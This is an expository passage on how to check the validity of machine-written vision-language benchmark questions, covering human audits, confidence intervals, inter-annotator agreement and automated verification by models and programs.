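The figure also doesn't measure how often models noticed that something was missing, because about a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical. Most models refused fewer than 5% of those, and refused false-premise and context-dependent questions more readily. It is debatable whether a model should refuse a subjective question at all. If someone asks whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things, a thoughtful opinion is a reasonable reply, whereas describing a blizzard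 around the elephants that isn't in the image is an error. For developers, results on the false-premise questions alone would be a better measure of how models handle absent things.

Every question in MoHoBench is meant to be unanswerable, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples when they trained models to refuse more often. They also tested the models on MMMU, the test of university subjects, whose questions have answers. Most of the trained models kept nearly all of their earlier MMMU score. But one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained only on COCO pictures, refused 99.9% of the unanswerable questions about HaloQuest pictures while its MMMU score fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. Judged by refusal rate alone, it would have looked like the best model in the experiment. A fair test of false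 premises therefore also needs questions with true premises, preferably about the same picture and in nearly the same words. If a picture shows a kettle but no pan, a model should have to object to "What colour is the pan?" and still answer "What colour is the kettle?"

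## How people check the questions, and what their figures show

Most teams that publish a model-written test have people check some of the questions, and many sum up the result in one number. That number can be an audited validity rate, the share of a sample of finished questions that checkers judge valid. It can also be a retention rate, the share of all candidate questions that survive filtering and review. A team that throws away half its candidates has a low retention rate, but the questions it keeps may be excellent.

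### Running a check, step by step

An audit starts with a random sample. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise sampling whole images instead of the separate labels on them, because the usual statistics assume that errors are independent. Errors in questions about the same image rarely are, since a generator that mistakes a kettle for a saucepan can write four bad questions about that image.

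A random sample may contain few questions of a rare type, so some teams check the same number from every category. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, did this for CulturalBind, a test about dishes, instruments and customs from around the world. GPT-5.2 wrote more than 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, and the team checked 20 from each of ten categories. Physical features account for 57% of the questions about visual attributes, but a third of those in the sample. If 5% of the questions about physical features and 15% of the other visual-attribute questions were faulty, a plain average over the visual-attribute categories would give 11.7%, but the true rate would be 9.3%. Weighting each category by its size corrects this.

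The sample should also come from the finished test. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers inspected 100 images from each of 15 categories of harm, along with one machine-written user request and one reply for each image. They judged 94.3% of these 4,500 images, requests and replies correct. The team then used the reviewers' findings to improve its prompts before the final round of construction, so the rate applies to a draft, and the finished dataset may be better.

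Checkers judge questions against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Unimodal Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) built MORE, a set of 12,000 questions that ChatGPT wrote from chains of facts about the main object in a picture. Checkers marked each question as valid, open to another answer, mismatched with its answer, or unclear. This rubric is quick to apply and catches several common faults, but it had no verdict for a question that misses its theme or that anyone could answer without the picture.

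A team can also ask checkers for simple observations and then apply a rule to decide whether an item is valid. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MMSafeAware, which tests whether models notice that a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be harmful together. Checkers said whether the picture was unsafe alone, whether the sentence was unsafe alone, and whether the sentence was unsafe given the picture. If most of them found the picture unsafe alone, for instance, the team discarded the pair from that part of the test. Checkers did not have to remember what made an item valid, and the team could see from their answers which condition had failed.

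Checkers also need practice with the rubric. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotators mentioned training them, and only one paper mentioned training experts. Experts need training too, since a radiologist knows what a scan shows but not how a particular team distinguishes an ambiguous question from a wrong answer key.

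#### Hiding the answer key

In MORE, checkers saw the answer key from the start. The reviewers in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* also saw the model's proposed answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Showing the answer saves time but makes it easy to approve one that merely sounds reasonable. For example, if the question is "What in this picture could catch fire?" and the key is "the chopping board", a checker who sees the key looks at the wooden board and approves, but one who has to answer first may write "the cable", which reveals that the question has two right answers.

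In *The World is Not Mono* (2026), a test of whether models can tell where sounds come from, two annotators independently answered 180 questions, ten from each of 18 types of task, before they saw the answer keys. They also judged whether each question was correct, had only one answer and fitted the recording. Under rules set in advance, 36 questions, a fifth of the sample, went to a further independent review. After that review, the annotators' answers matched the key on 172 questions (95.6%).

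The same method works for pictures if the form lets people say that a question has no answer. Otherwise, someone asked for the colour of a pan that isn't in the picture has to guess, and the fault in the question goes unnoticed.

Reviewers who know the intended answer may also overlook gaps in a picture. For *GSM8K-V*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2025) turned 1,319 school maths problems into sequences of generated pictures. Two trained reviewers compared each sequence with the original text and solution, and the team redrew faulty pictures until every item passed. People who later answered from the pictures alone got 91.15% right. Some of their errors were surely slips in counting or arithmetic, but others may have come from details that only someone who had read the original problem would easily see. A team could directly measure the effect of seeing the answer key by giving the same questions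 to two groups and showing the key to only one.

#### Settling disputes and repairing questions

Checkers should judge alone, because agreement reached in discussion is not evidence that each would have noticed the fault. If they disagree, they need a rule for settling the disagreement. In MORE, a senior annotator settled disputes between two junior ones. MMSafeAware used the majority judgment of three checkers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, a program grouped the answers of two or three reviewers by meaning and chose the largest group. Ties went to corrections that a reviewer had made with high confidence.

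*MVP-Bench* (Li, Xie and Kan, 2024) used the strictest of these rules. It pairs photographs with edited versions in which a person seems to be doing or feeling something different, and ChatGPT wrote the questions from the plans for the edits. Two of the authors read all 3,205 questions and kept only those they both accepted.

The last decision is whether to delete or repair a faulty question. Tan and colleagues repaired every reworded template that their annotators had rejected. They later dropped seven of the 320 because there were too few wrong options, so they kept 97.8% even though 12.2% had been faulty. A repaired question is in effect a new one and needs another check. Li and colleagues made such a check when they replaced wrong options that were too close to the truth.

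### Published rates and why they differ

The first table gives audited validity rates and the second gives retention rates. All apply to the generators named and to the dates given.

| Test | Source | Generator | Sample and checkers | What counted as good | Audited rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE, 2024 | Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT | 100 questions; two junior annotators and a senior one | Valid, clear, one answer, matching key | 91% |
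| SafeAtlas-VL, August 2026 | Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.6V and others | 1,500 images, each with a request and a reply; human reviewers | Fits the harm category, the image and the context | 94.3% |
| CulturalBind, October 2026 | Nikandrou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 200 questions with answers; the team | Clear, with one right answer | 89.3% and 90.5% |
| | | | | Answer supported by Wikipedia | 94.6% and 96.5% |

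The two figures for CulturalBind are for encyclopedic questions and for questions about visual attributes.

| Test | Source | Who wrote the items | Who reviewed them | Rule | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP-Bench, 2024 | Li and colleagues | ChatGPT | Two of the authors, all 3,205 questions | Both must accept | 58.4% (1,872 questions) |
| MMSafeAware, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | People | Three annotators with bachelor's degrees, all pairs | Majority vote | 95.3% (4.7% discarded) |

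MMSafeAware kept more of its items, but that does not show it is the better test. People designed its pairs by hand, so its rate does not measure a generator. Li and colleagues also rejected questions because the image editor had spoiled the picture, and those rejections are weak evidence about ChatGPT's ability to write questions.

A strict review lowers the retention rate but makes the test better. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate questions are invalid. A lenient reviewer who removes two of the invalid questions keeps 98, of which 8% are invalid. A strict reviewer who removes nine invalid questions and 20 good ones keeps 71, of which 1.4% are invalid. Retention rates also fall when a team discards items for reasons other than validity, such as an imprecise outline in Ground-V or a small object in ContraSense.

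The audited rates are not comparable with one another either, because they depend on what the checkers looked for. Within a single sample in the CulturalBind audit, about 90% of the questions were clear, and about 95% of the answers had support in the source. For the encyclopedic questions, the share that passed both checks could be anywhere from 83.9% to 89.3%, depending on how much the faults overlapped. The 91% for MORE already combines several criteria, so comparing it with CulturalBind's 95% would make MORE look worse than it is.

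The audits also differ in what they checked the material against. In CulturalBind, an answer was "faithful" if the Wikipedia article supported it, whether or not the picture did. Typical failures were "where" questions that did not say whether the answer should be a region or a country, and incomplete answers such as "coconut" for "lentils and coconut". Of the three audits, only SafeAtlas-VL included the intended theme in its criteria, which in this case was a category of harm. But only a third of the 4,500 pieces were requests, and the rest were images and replies.

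Figures for the same dataset can differ widely depending on the task people are given. The finished SafeAtlas-VL has five levels of risk, and three annotators compared pairs of items to test whether people would rank them in the same order as the labels. When the items came from neighbouring levels, the annotators judged the one with the higher label riskier in only 61.8% of cases and saw no difference in another 22.4%. These results do not contradict the 94.3%, because the earlier reviewers had not judged fine gradations of risk.

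### What a sample of 100 can show

Suppose that checkers accept 95 of 100 questions drawn at random. The true share of valid questions in the whole test is probably not exactly 95%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share accepted, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.95$ and $n=100$, it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. In a test of 12,158 questions, the size of MoHoBench, that would mean between about 260 and 1,360 invalid questions.

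Klie and colleagues recommend a slightly more cautious method, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives 88.7% to 98.4% here. They warn against the simple formula in many textbooks, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, because it is unreliable when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, and a good test should have a rate close to 100%.

For MORE, 91 of 100 questions were valid, which gives a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 95.2%. The full set has 12,000 questions, so about 580 to 1,950 of them could plausibly be invalid.

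#### Several questions about one image

These intervals are too narrow if the sample contains several questions about each image. The effective size of such a sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per image and $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on questions about the same image. If $\rho$ is 0, each question adds as much information as a question about a new image. If it is 1, all the questions about an image stand or fall together, and the extra ones add nothing.

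The 100 questions that Zhu and colleagues rated for MoHoBench covered only 25 images, with four questions on each. If the correlation between questions on the same image is 0.3, a plausible value chosen for illustration, the 100 questions give only as much information as $100/1.9$, or about 53, independent ones. If checkers had accepted 95% of them, the confidence interval would widen to between 85.5% and 98.4%, or roughly 200 to 1,770 invalid questions in the whole test. Rating one question from each of 100 images would have avoided this loss of precision, but the checkers would have had to study more images.

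Clustering matters less in a very large sample. The 4,500 pieces from SafeAtlas-VL came from 1,500 images, so the same correlation would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,800. The margin of error on the 94.3% would still be less than one percentage point. For this dataset, what the reviewers counted as correct and when they checked are much bigger sources of doubt than sample size.

#### How many questions to check

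*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found that the median sample for estimating an error rate was 200 items, and that no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. It recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if that is smaller. If checkers accept 95% of 500 independent questions, the Wilson interval for the acceptance rate is 92.7% to 96.6%. In a test of 12,158 questions, that corresponds to between about 410 and 890 invalid questions.

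A developer who only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough can check fewer questions. Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, a factory inspection method that required up to 50% fewer checks in their comparisons. The developer sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risks of rejecting a good batch and of accepting a bad one. These four numbers determine how many questions to inspect and how many faults to tolerate.

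For example, a developer might want to accept a large batch with 2% invalid questions at least 95% of the time, but a batch with 8% invalid questions at most 10% of the time. The smallest plan that achieves this is to check 98 questions and accept the batch if no more than four are invalid. The result is a decision to accept or reject the batch, not an estimate of its error rate. This method suits a team that generates questions in batches and can change the prompt after a failure.

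### What agreement between checkers means

Teams often report how often two checkers gave the same verdict. This looks impressive when nearly all the questions are good, because two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never notice the same fault. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

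Suppose that two checkers each accept 95% of 200 questions and agree on 93%. By chance they would agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$, so kappa is $(0.93-0.905)/0.095$, or about 0.26. The counts show why it is so low:

| | Second checker accepts | Second checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First checker accepts | 183 | 7 |
| First checker rejects | 7 | 3 |

The two checkers rejected 17 questions between them, but both rejected only three of these. The 93% agreement comes mostly from questions that were easy to approve, while the low kappa shows that the checkers mostly found different faults.

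In *SciToT* (2026), a test in which models search for scientific papers from vague descriptions, annotators gave the top relevance rating in 92.5% of their judgments, but their agreement was limited after correcting for chance. The paper suggests that the uneven distribution of ratings may explain this. That may be right, but with so few low ratings, there is also little evidence that the annotators could recognize an irrelevant description.

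A lower percentage of agreement can come with a much higher kappa. The two authors who checked MVP-Bench agreed on 89.67% of their verdicts, less than in the example above, but they rejected a large share of the questions, so chance agreement was much lower than in that example. If the 58.4% that survived are the questions both accepted at first, kappa was about 0.78. In *The World is Not Mono*, annotators chose the same answer on 85% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.81. Their agreement on whether a question was correct was higher, at 90%, but its kappa was only 0.65.

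Some teams use a version of kappa that does not depend on how many questions people accept. *Multimodal QUD* (2026), which collects questions about scientific figures, used Randolph's kappa because its ratings were unevenly distributed. This version sets $p_e$ to one divided by the number of possible verdicts. In the example with 200 questions, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.86. The checkers' verdicts are the same in both cases, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the name of its formula.

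Chen and colleagues report an agreement of "88.6% (Cohen's kappa)" for MORE, which could be either the raw agreement or kappa itself. If each annotator accepted about 91% of the questions, a raw agreement of 88.6% would give a kappa of only about 0.3, while a kappa of 0.886 would mean that the annotators disagreed on about two questions in 100.

Agreement figures can also show that two numbers in a paper measure different things. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* reports 98.3% agreement on whether the key was correct, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, for the questions that Gemini wrote from images alone. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so these two figures imply that reviewers marked only 6% or 7% of the keys as incorrect. Yet the final correction rate for the same questions was 42.8%. Perhaps reviewers often improved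 the wording of keys they had marked as correct. If so, the 42.8% overstates how often Gemini was wrong.

Very high agreement does not prove that the verdicts are right. *MM-CoT* (2025) tests step-by-step reasoning about pictures and videos. Three experts cross-checked 1,500 items and reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.86 on four criteria. The paper concludes from the highest figure that the visual evidence is unambiguous. The kappas show that the experts applied the criteria in much the same way, but all three could have made the same mistake, and kappa does not measure how many items passed.

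### Faults that every checker misses

All the calculations so far assume that the checkers' verdicts are correct, which is risky, as the text dataset TACRED shows. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* reports that the dataset's creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later rechecked every item and found 23.9%. The Wilson interval for the first estimate is 4.4% to 10.1%, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap. The first checkers must have missed many errors or applied a more lenient standard.

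If $v$ is the true share of invalid questions, $s$ the share of these that checkers catch, and $f$ the share of valid questions that they wrongly reject, the share they reject is

$$r=sv+f(1-v), \quad \text{so} \quad v=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

If checkers reject 5% of a test's questions, and they catch 60% of the invalid ones and wrongly reject 1% of the valid ones, then 6.8% of the questions they checked are invalid. For TACRED, if the recheck was right and the first checkers raised no false alarms, the first checkers caught only about 28% of the errors.

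To estimate $s$, a developer can add questions with known faults to the sample and count how many the checkers catch. The survey found such control questions in only 9% of papers with human annotators. For a visual test, the control questions should include off-theme and absent-element questions as well as questions with wrong keys.

#### Majority votes

Taking a majority vote among several checkers works well for obvious faults but poorly for subtle ones. If each of three independent checkers notices an obvious fault 80% of the time, at least two will notice it 90% of the time. But if each notices a subtle fault only 30% of the time, at least two will notice it just 22% of the time, which is worse than using one checker. At least one of the three would notice it 66% of the time.

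Deleting every question that anyone objects to would discard too many valid ones. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of the valid questions, 14% of them will draw an objection from at least one of the three checkers. It is better to review a question further after a single objection, as *The World is Not Mono* did with disputed and possibly defective questions. AutoBench-V's five students voted by majority, so a fault that only one or two noticed would not have lowered its published rates.

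These calculations also assume that checkers make independent mistakes, but they may all make the same mistake on the question about the fire inspector and the fruit.

#### Authors as checkers

Authors often check their own tests, as they did for MVP-Bench. They know best what the questions should measure, which helps them spot off-theme ones. But that knowledge makes it easy to read the intended meaning into a vague question. An author who knows that the expected answer to "Where is this dish eaten?" is a country may not notice that "in the south" also answers it well. Authors also have an interest in a high validity rate.

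A good division of labour is for outsiders to answer the questions without the key and for authors to judge whether the questions fit the theme. Li and colleagues also had people answer a random sample of the finished MVP-Bench. These people got more than 95% right, which is stronger evidence for the authors' keys than the authors' agreement with each other.

#### Missing expertise

Some questions need checkers who know the subject. One question in MORE shows a Chrysler PT Cruiser and asks "What brand follows this vehicle in its product line?" The key is Fiat, because the database lists the Fiat 500X as the car's successor. A checker who knows little about cars and sees this key has hardly any reason to object, and a second checker with the same background is unlikely to object either.

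Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonVQA*, had 20 people judge 50 questions each, and 96% of the 1,000 were rated correct. The questions, such as "How tall is this church?", were made by filling templates with facts from a database. The participants were chosen for their use of English at work or in their studies, which doesn't equip them to verify a building's height. The errors they found were mostly in numbers that are easy to look up, such as the areas of cities. Apparently only one person judged each question, so agreement couldn't be measured.

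*Multimodal QUD* asked scientists to judge questions about figures from their own papers. They rated the questions on seven aspects, including whether the answer was correct, whether the figure was needed and whether the question mattered to the paper's main argument. They also reworded 80 questions. Few people could judge these points as well, and the scientists had not written the questions themselves. Such checkers are expensive and hard to recruit, so a team may have to reserve them for questions whose answers general reviewers cannot verify.

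### What a report of a check should state

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a test. Even the number of questions behind it can be unclear. In the CulturalBind audit, the three categories of visual attributes should have contributed 60 questions, but 90.5% of 60 is 54.3. The team may have weighted the categories by size, and the raw counts would have settled the matter. At a minimum, a report should state:

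- the generator, its version and the date, and whether the sample came from the finished test;
- how many candidates there were, and how many the team kept, repaired and deleted, with the reasons;
- how the team drew the sample, how many images and questions it contained, and any weighting;
- the full rubric, with a separate count for each kind of fault;
- who the checkers were, what they knew about the subject, how they were trained and whether they had helped to build the test;
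- whether they saw the key before judging, and whether they judged alone;
- how many verdicts were in dispute, and how the team settled them;
- the number of questions accepted, with an interval that allows for several questions about one image;
- the raw agreement and a named chance-corrected measure, both calculated before disputes were settled.

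## Having models and programs check the questions

Checking every question by hand is slow, so many developers have software discard the bad ones first. They can use the generator itself, a second model, a vote among several answers, or a program that works out the answer. All four methods take little human effort. They differ mainly in where their evidence about the image comes from, which determines which of the generator's mistakes they can catch.

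### Letting the generator check itself

*Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SENA, a system in which a vision-language model trains itself using only unlabelled images. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, first writes a question about an image. It then receives the image and question again, with instructions to repeat the question if it can answer it from the image and otherwise to write a new one. The model does this only once, so it doesn't check any new question it writes.

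In one published example, "What is the name of the person in the image?" became "What is the man carrying on his back?", which a viewer can answer. In another, a question about an invented phone became "What is building with the clock on it?", which is about something visible, but its wording is garbled.

Tan and colleagues write that a single check repairs most poor questions, but their evidence is the model's performance after training, not a count of valid questions. On the yes/no part of AMBER, a hallucination test, the original model scored 71.7%. After one round of training, it scored 70.4% without the check and 71.6% with it. The check therefore seems to have removed most of the harm that bad questions did on this test, but these scores are weak evidence of how many bad questions remained.

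The main weakness is that the model keeps any question it can answer, and models readily answer questions with false premises. In an example from the same paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked to "Describe the person playing tennis in this photo" and described a woman holding a racket, although the photograph shows only a racket and a ball. The model would probably have kept this request if it had written it.

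Rewriting can also lose the theme, because the new question only has to depend on the image. For the kitchen photograph, a model that correctly rejects the absent-element question "Is the pan on the hob unattended?" might replace it with an off-theme one, such as "How many oranges are on the board?" Tan and colleagues noticed that some replacements focused on the most prominent objects. For a test, it is safer to delete a rejected question, or at least to repeat the theme in the second prompt.

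### Having a model score each question

A model can also judge questions against a list of criteria. In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (June 2026), a model being trained proposes questions, and a copy from before the training rewrites them to be harder and then filters them. The filter prompt has the model list everything the question mentions, mark each thing as easy or hard to find, and list the reasoning steps. A question should survive only if the image answers it, the proposed answer agrees with the image, it asks only one thing, and it is harder than the first draft in at least one respect.

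Filtering made the questions harder. After training on filtered questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote new questions that averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 after training on unfiltered ones. This average combines four measures of difficulty, scored by GPT-5.4, with a measure of how much the questions differ from one another, but it doesn't include validity.

Student researchers scored 100 of the questions on the same four measures as GPT-5.4. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.66 for interpreting the scene, 0.45 for finding the evidence, 0.42 for spatial reasoning and 0.36 for how much of the image a question draws on. GPT-5.4's scores are therefore a rough guide to difficulty. The comparison can't show whether GPT-5.4 would notice a wrong answer key, because it received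 only the image and the question.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVQA-G*, gave the scoring to a different and much larger model. MiniCPM-o 2.6, with about eight billion parameters, drafts a question and an answer and names the object that supports the answer. A separate detection model, GroundingDINO, then draws a box around that object. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then reasons through the draft step by step and scores each step from 0 to 1. The total is

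$$S = 0.7\,S_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{box}},$$

where each part is the average over its steps. A draft passes if $S$ is at least 0.9. If it fails, another model reads the criticism and revises the instructions for the next attempt, up to a limit of five rounds. On two collections of photographs, 91.8% and 89.2% of the images ended with a draft that passed.

Those are pass rates from the system's own checker, so they don't show how many drafts were valid. People redrew the boxes for a sample from the first collection, and 72% of the system's boxes matched theirs closely enough to count as correct. The standard was strict, since only 56% of the collection's original human-drawn boxes met it. Hu and colleagues evaluated the questions and answers only with other automatic scores.

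The design also has two weaknesses. First, an average can hide a fault that ruins the question. If four of five steps score 1 and the step "the pan is visible" scores 0.3, the answer part is 0.86, and with a perfect box the total is 0.902, which passes. Second, repeated attempts make a bad question more likely to pass. If an image doesn't suit the theme, so that every draft is bad, and the checker wrongly passes one bad draft in ten, the chance that a bad draft gets through within five attempts is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent. AutoBench-V has the same risk because it redraws a picture until it passes.

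### Taking a majority vote

When nobody has supplied an answer key, a developer can have a model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and use the most common answer as the key. Heakl and colleagues compared this method with a model judge and with their own program-based method on the same 500 questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. The vote used five answers and needed more than 30% agreement, so two matching answers could be enough. The judge chose from the same five answers. Human raters then checked the keys. Their percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of questions:

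| Source of the key | Kept | Correct keys | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 460 | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 454 | 373 | 81 |
| Program, with checks | 380 | 359 | 21 |

The program-based method kept far fewer questions than the vote, but it kept slightly more with correct keys and about a fifth as many with wrong ones. The judge kept 14 more correct keys than the program-based method but also 60 more wrong ones, which is a bad trade-off for a test.

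Taking the majority vote of a model's repeated answers corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and taking more answers lowers this further. Voting therefore reduces accuracy on hard questions that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

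Training loops can make this problem worse. VisPlay rewards the question writer for questions that the answering model is unsure about. Heakl and colleagues cite estimates that the accuracy of VisPlay's answer keys fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

A vote also can't reveal a false premise unless a model rejects the premise in some of the answers. If an image contains no pan, but a model replies "black" all five times it is asked "What colour is the pan?", the vote produces a unanimous key of "black".

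### Letting a program work out the answer

A program can count, compare and add without error, but only after a person or a machine has turned the picture into data. Three systems do this in different ways.

#### PROVE: programs that search a caption

*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called PROVE, which started from 5,000 photographs with captions written by people, averaging 136 words. A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph of about 41 facts. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers for each image, and for each question a short Python program that was supposed to find the answer in the graph. For "How many oranges are on the board?", the program would look up "orange" and return its count.

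The system ran every program. It discarded 18.3% of the questions because their programs failed and 9.8% because their programs gave answers that differed in meaning from GPT-4o's. Further filters removed about half of the rest, including vague or trivial questions, near-duplicates, and questions that a vision model judged inconsistent with the image. On these figures, about 36% of the candidates survived. The finished test has 10,600 questions, up from 10,500 in the first version from October 2024.

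Three annotators checked each question in a sample of 170. By majority vote, they judged 95.9% of the questions relevant and 98.2% of the answers correct. Even allowing for the small sample (the Wilson interval for the answers is 94.9% to 99.4%), this is a very good result for a 2024 generator. It is probably due in large part to the captions, which people wrote.

The programs prove less than their name suggests, because a partial match can be enough. One published answer is that some cargo carts are grouped together on the left and right in front of a plane. The program returned only that there are several carts and that they are grouped together, so it did not confirm their position or the plane. Another published question is what would change if a vehicle's windows had a dark tint. The answer, that it might be harder to see inside, comes from general knowledge, and searching a scene graph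 could not establish it.

The filters also removed some good questions. A sound question can fail because GPT-4o made a coding mistake in the program that checks it, or because the caption omits the detail it asks about. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes questions that are hard to verify.

#### MMBench-Live: a verifier that can't see the image

In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that refreshes MMBench, an established multiple-choice test, with new images from the web. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write the questions, each with an answer and a plan for reaching it.

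Specialised tools then carry out the plan on the image. One finds objects, one estimates depth, one recognises attributes such as colour, and two read text. Qwen3, a text-only model, answers the question from the tools' outputs, without access to the image. The system keeps the question only if Qwen3's answer matches the proposed answer.

Liu and colleagues drew three fresh samples, each with 10% of the images in every task, and checked the questions by hand. They found 96.06% of the answers correct. At that rate, about 230 of the 5,900 questions have a wrong answer in the key.

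One of these errors involves a photograph of about 20 toy cars in a grid turned to look like a diamond. According to the key, a yellow car and an orange car are in the same diagonal row. The tools reported the cars' colours and positions correctly, and Qwen3 confirmed the key because one car is up and to the right of the other. But because the grid is tilted, cars lined up in that direction form an ordinary row. Qwen3 also rejected an option about a purple car partly because no tool had reported one in the right place, which is weak evidence unless the tools had examined every car.

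The 96.06% applies only to the answers, and some of the published plans are faulty. Two of them end with a different option letter from the key, perhaps because the system reordered the options afterwards. Another plan, for counting glass bottles, reaches a count of eight and then uses the web page's title, which mentions an "8 Pack", as confirmation. The title describes the product and may not match the photograph, and the tested model can't see it.

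#### Program-Verified Self-Evolution: checking each fact

The method of Heakl and colleagues (September 2026), whose templates turn a small model's description of the image into questions and keys, has no human caption to rely on. Each question therefore has to pass three checks:

1. The same model looks at the image again and confirms each fact that the template used, one short claim at a time. A single "no" removes the question.
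2. The model tries to answer four times without the image. If more than half of its guesses are right, the question goes.
3. The model answers eight times with the image. The question stays only if some answers are right and some are wrong.

The third check discards questions that are always or never answered correctly, because a model learns little from them. If a developer used this check to build a test, it would discard valid easy questions, and the developer would have to decide whether that was worthwhile.

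Checking each fact separately works better than judging the whole description at once. Heakl and colleagues used each method to choose training examples for the model that describes the images. With separate checks, 96.1% of the resulting keys were correct, compared with 94.0% with a single verdict. One reason is that, under a single verdict, a description with one error gets the same "no" as a description with five.

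A question about a chart of spending as a share of GDP shows both the value and the limit of this check. The model recorded 24 values, up to 2023, and the program added the three highest to get the answer key, 14.4. When the model read the chart again, it got different numbers for the last three values, so the system dropped the question. The key was wrong, but the chart also continued to 2030, with even higher values that the model hadn't recorded. The data format allowed no more than 24 points, which probably explains why the record stopped at 2023. If the model had read those 24 correctly, every fact would have passed and the key would still have been wrong, because the check covers only the facts that were recorded.

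Programs are also less reliable checks when a model writes them along with the questions. When fixed templates supplied the programs and the model only reworded the questions, at least 99.1% of the reworded questions still matched their programs. When a model wrote both, in the style of PROVE, only 85.3% matched. In the other cases, the program ran without errors but computed the answer to a different question. This rate doesn't apply to PROVE itself, which used the much stronger GPT-4o and further filters.

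### When the checker makes the same mistake

The case against letting a model check its own questions can be put as a short argument:

1. A check catches an error only if the checker does not make the same error.
2. A model that misreads something in an image tends to misread it again.
3. A model will therefore approve many of the questions that it based on a misreading.
4. So a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that a question is valid.

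The dispute is over the second premise. Heakl and colleagues tested it by extracting 1,170 short claims from 150 of their model's image descriptions and adding 247 false ones, made by changing a number or a label. The model rejected 244 of the 247 added claims, so it doesn't approve everything.

However, the model did not make the planted errors itself. It accepted 94.4% of the 1,170 claims from its own descriptions, but a hand check of 150 samples found only 87.6% of such claims correct. If that figure also holds for these descriptions, 12.4% of the claims were false, but the model rejected only 5.6%. Even if every claim it rejected was false, it would have caught only 45% of its own errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

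This estimate is rough, since the two samples may differ and the human raters may have been stricter. Two larger models also accepted about 93% of the claims, so vision-language models in general may share many of the errors. That would be a problem for checks by a second model as well as for self-checks.

The risk also depends on what the claim is about. Of the claims that the model had accepted, at least two of four other models rejected 26.7% of those about arrows in diagrams, 8.3% of those about chart values and none of those about whether an object was present. A self-check may therefore be adequate for questions about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a kettle?", but poor for questions about arrows, such as "Which step follows evaporation?"

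#### Two replies

One reply is that checking can be easier than writing. To write a question, a model has to search the image, choose a detail and work out an answer, while a checker may only need to confirm that the image shows a kettle. The better results from separate facts support this, as do the PVFH-Bench results on direct questions and false premises. The reply holds for slips of attention or arithmetic, but not when the model can't tell a kettle from a saucepan, because that difficulty is the same in both tasks.

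The other reply is that tools make different mistakes from the generator. A program that reads text doesn't rely on what kitchens usually contain, so it is unlikely to report a hob that isn't there. This is a good reason to use tools, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent of the generator's. Tools can correct errors of sight without correcting errors of reasoning. With the toy cars, the generator and the verifier came from different companies, and the verifier couldn't see the picture, yet both misjudged the tilted grid.

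Using a checker from a different model family may not be enough either. In the comparison by Heakl and colleagues, a small model from another family accepted 5.7% of the planted errors, compared with 1.2% for the original checker. They conclude that an independent check needs a larger model. Part of their evidence is that the larger models agreed closely with one another, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

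#### What shared errors cost

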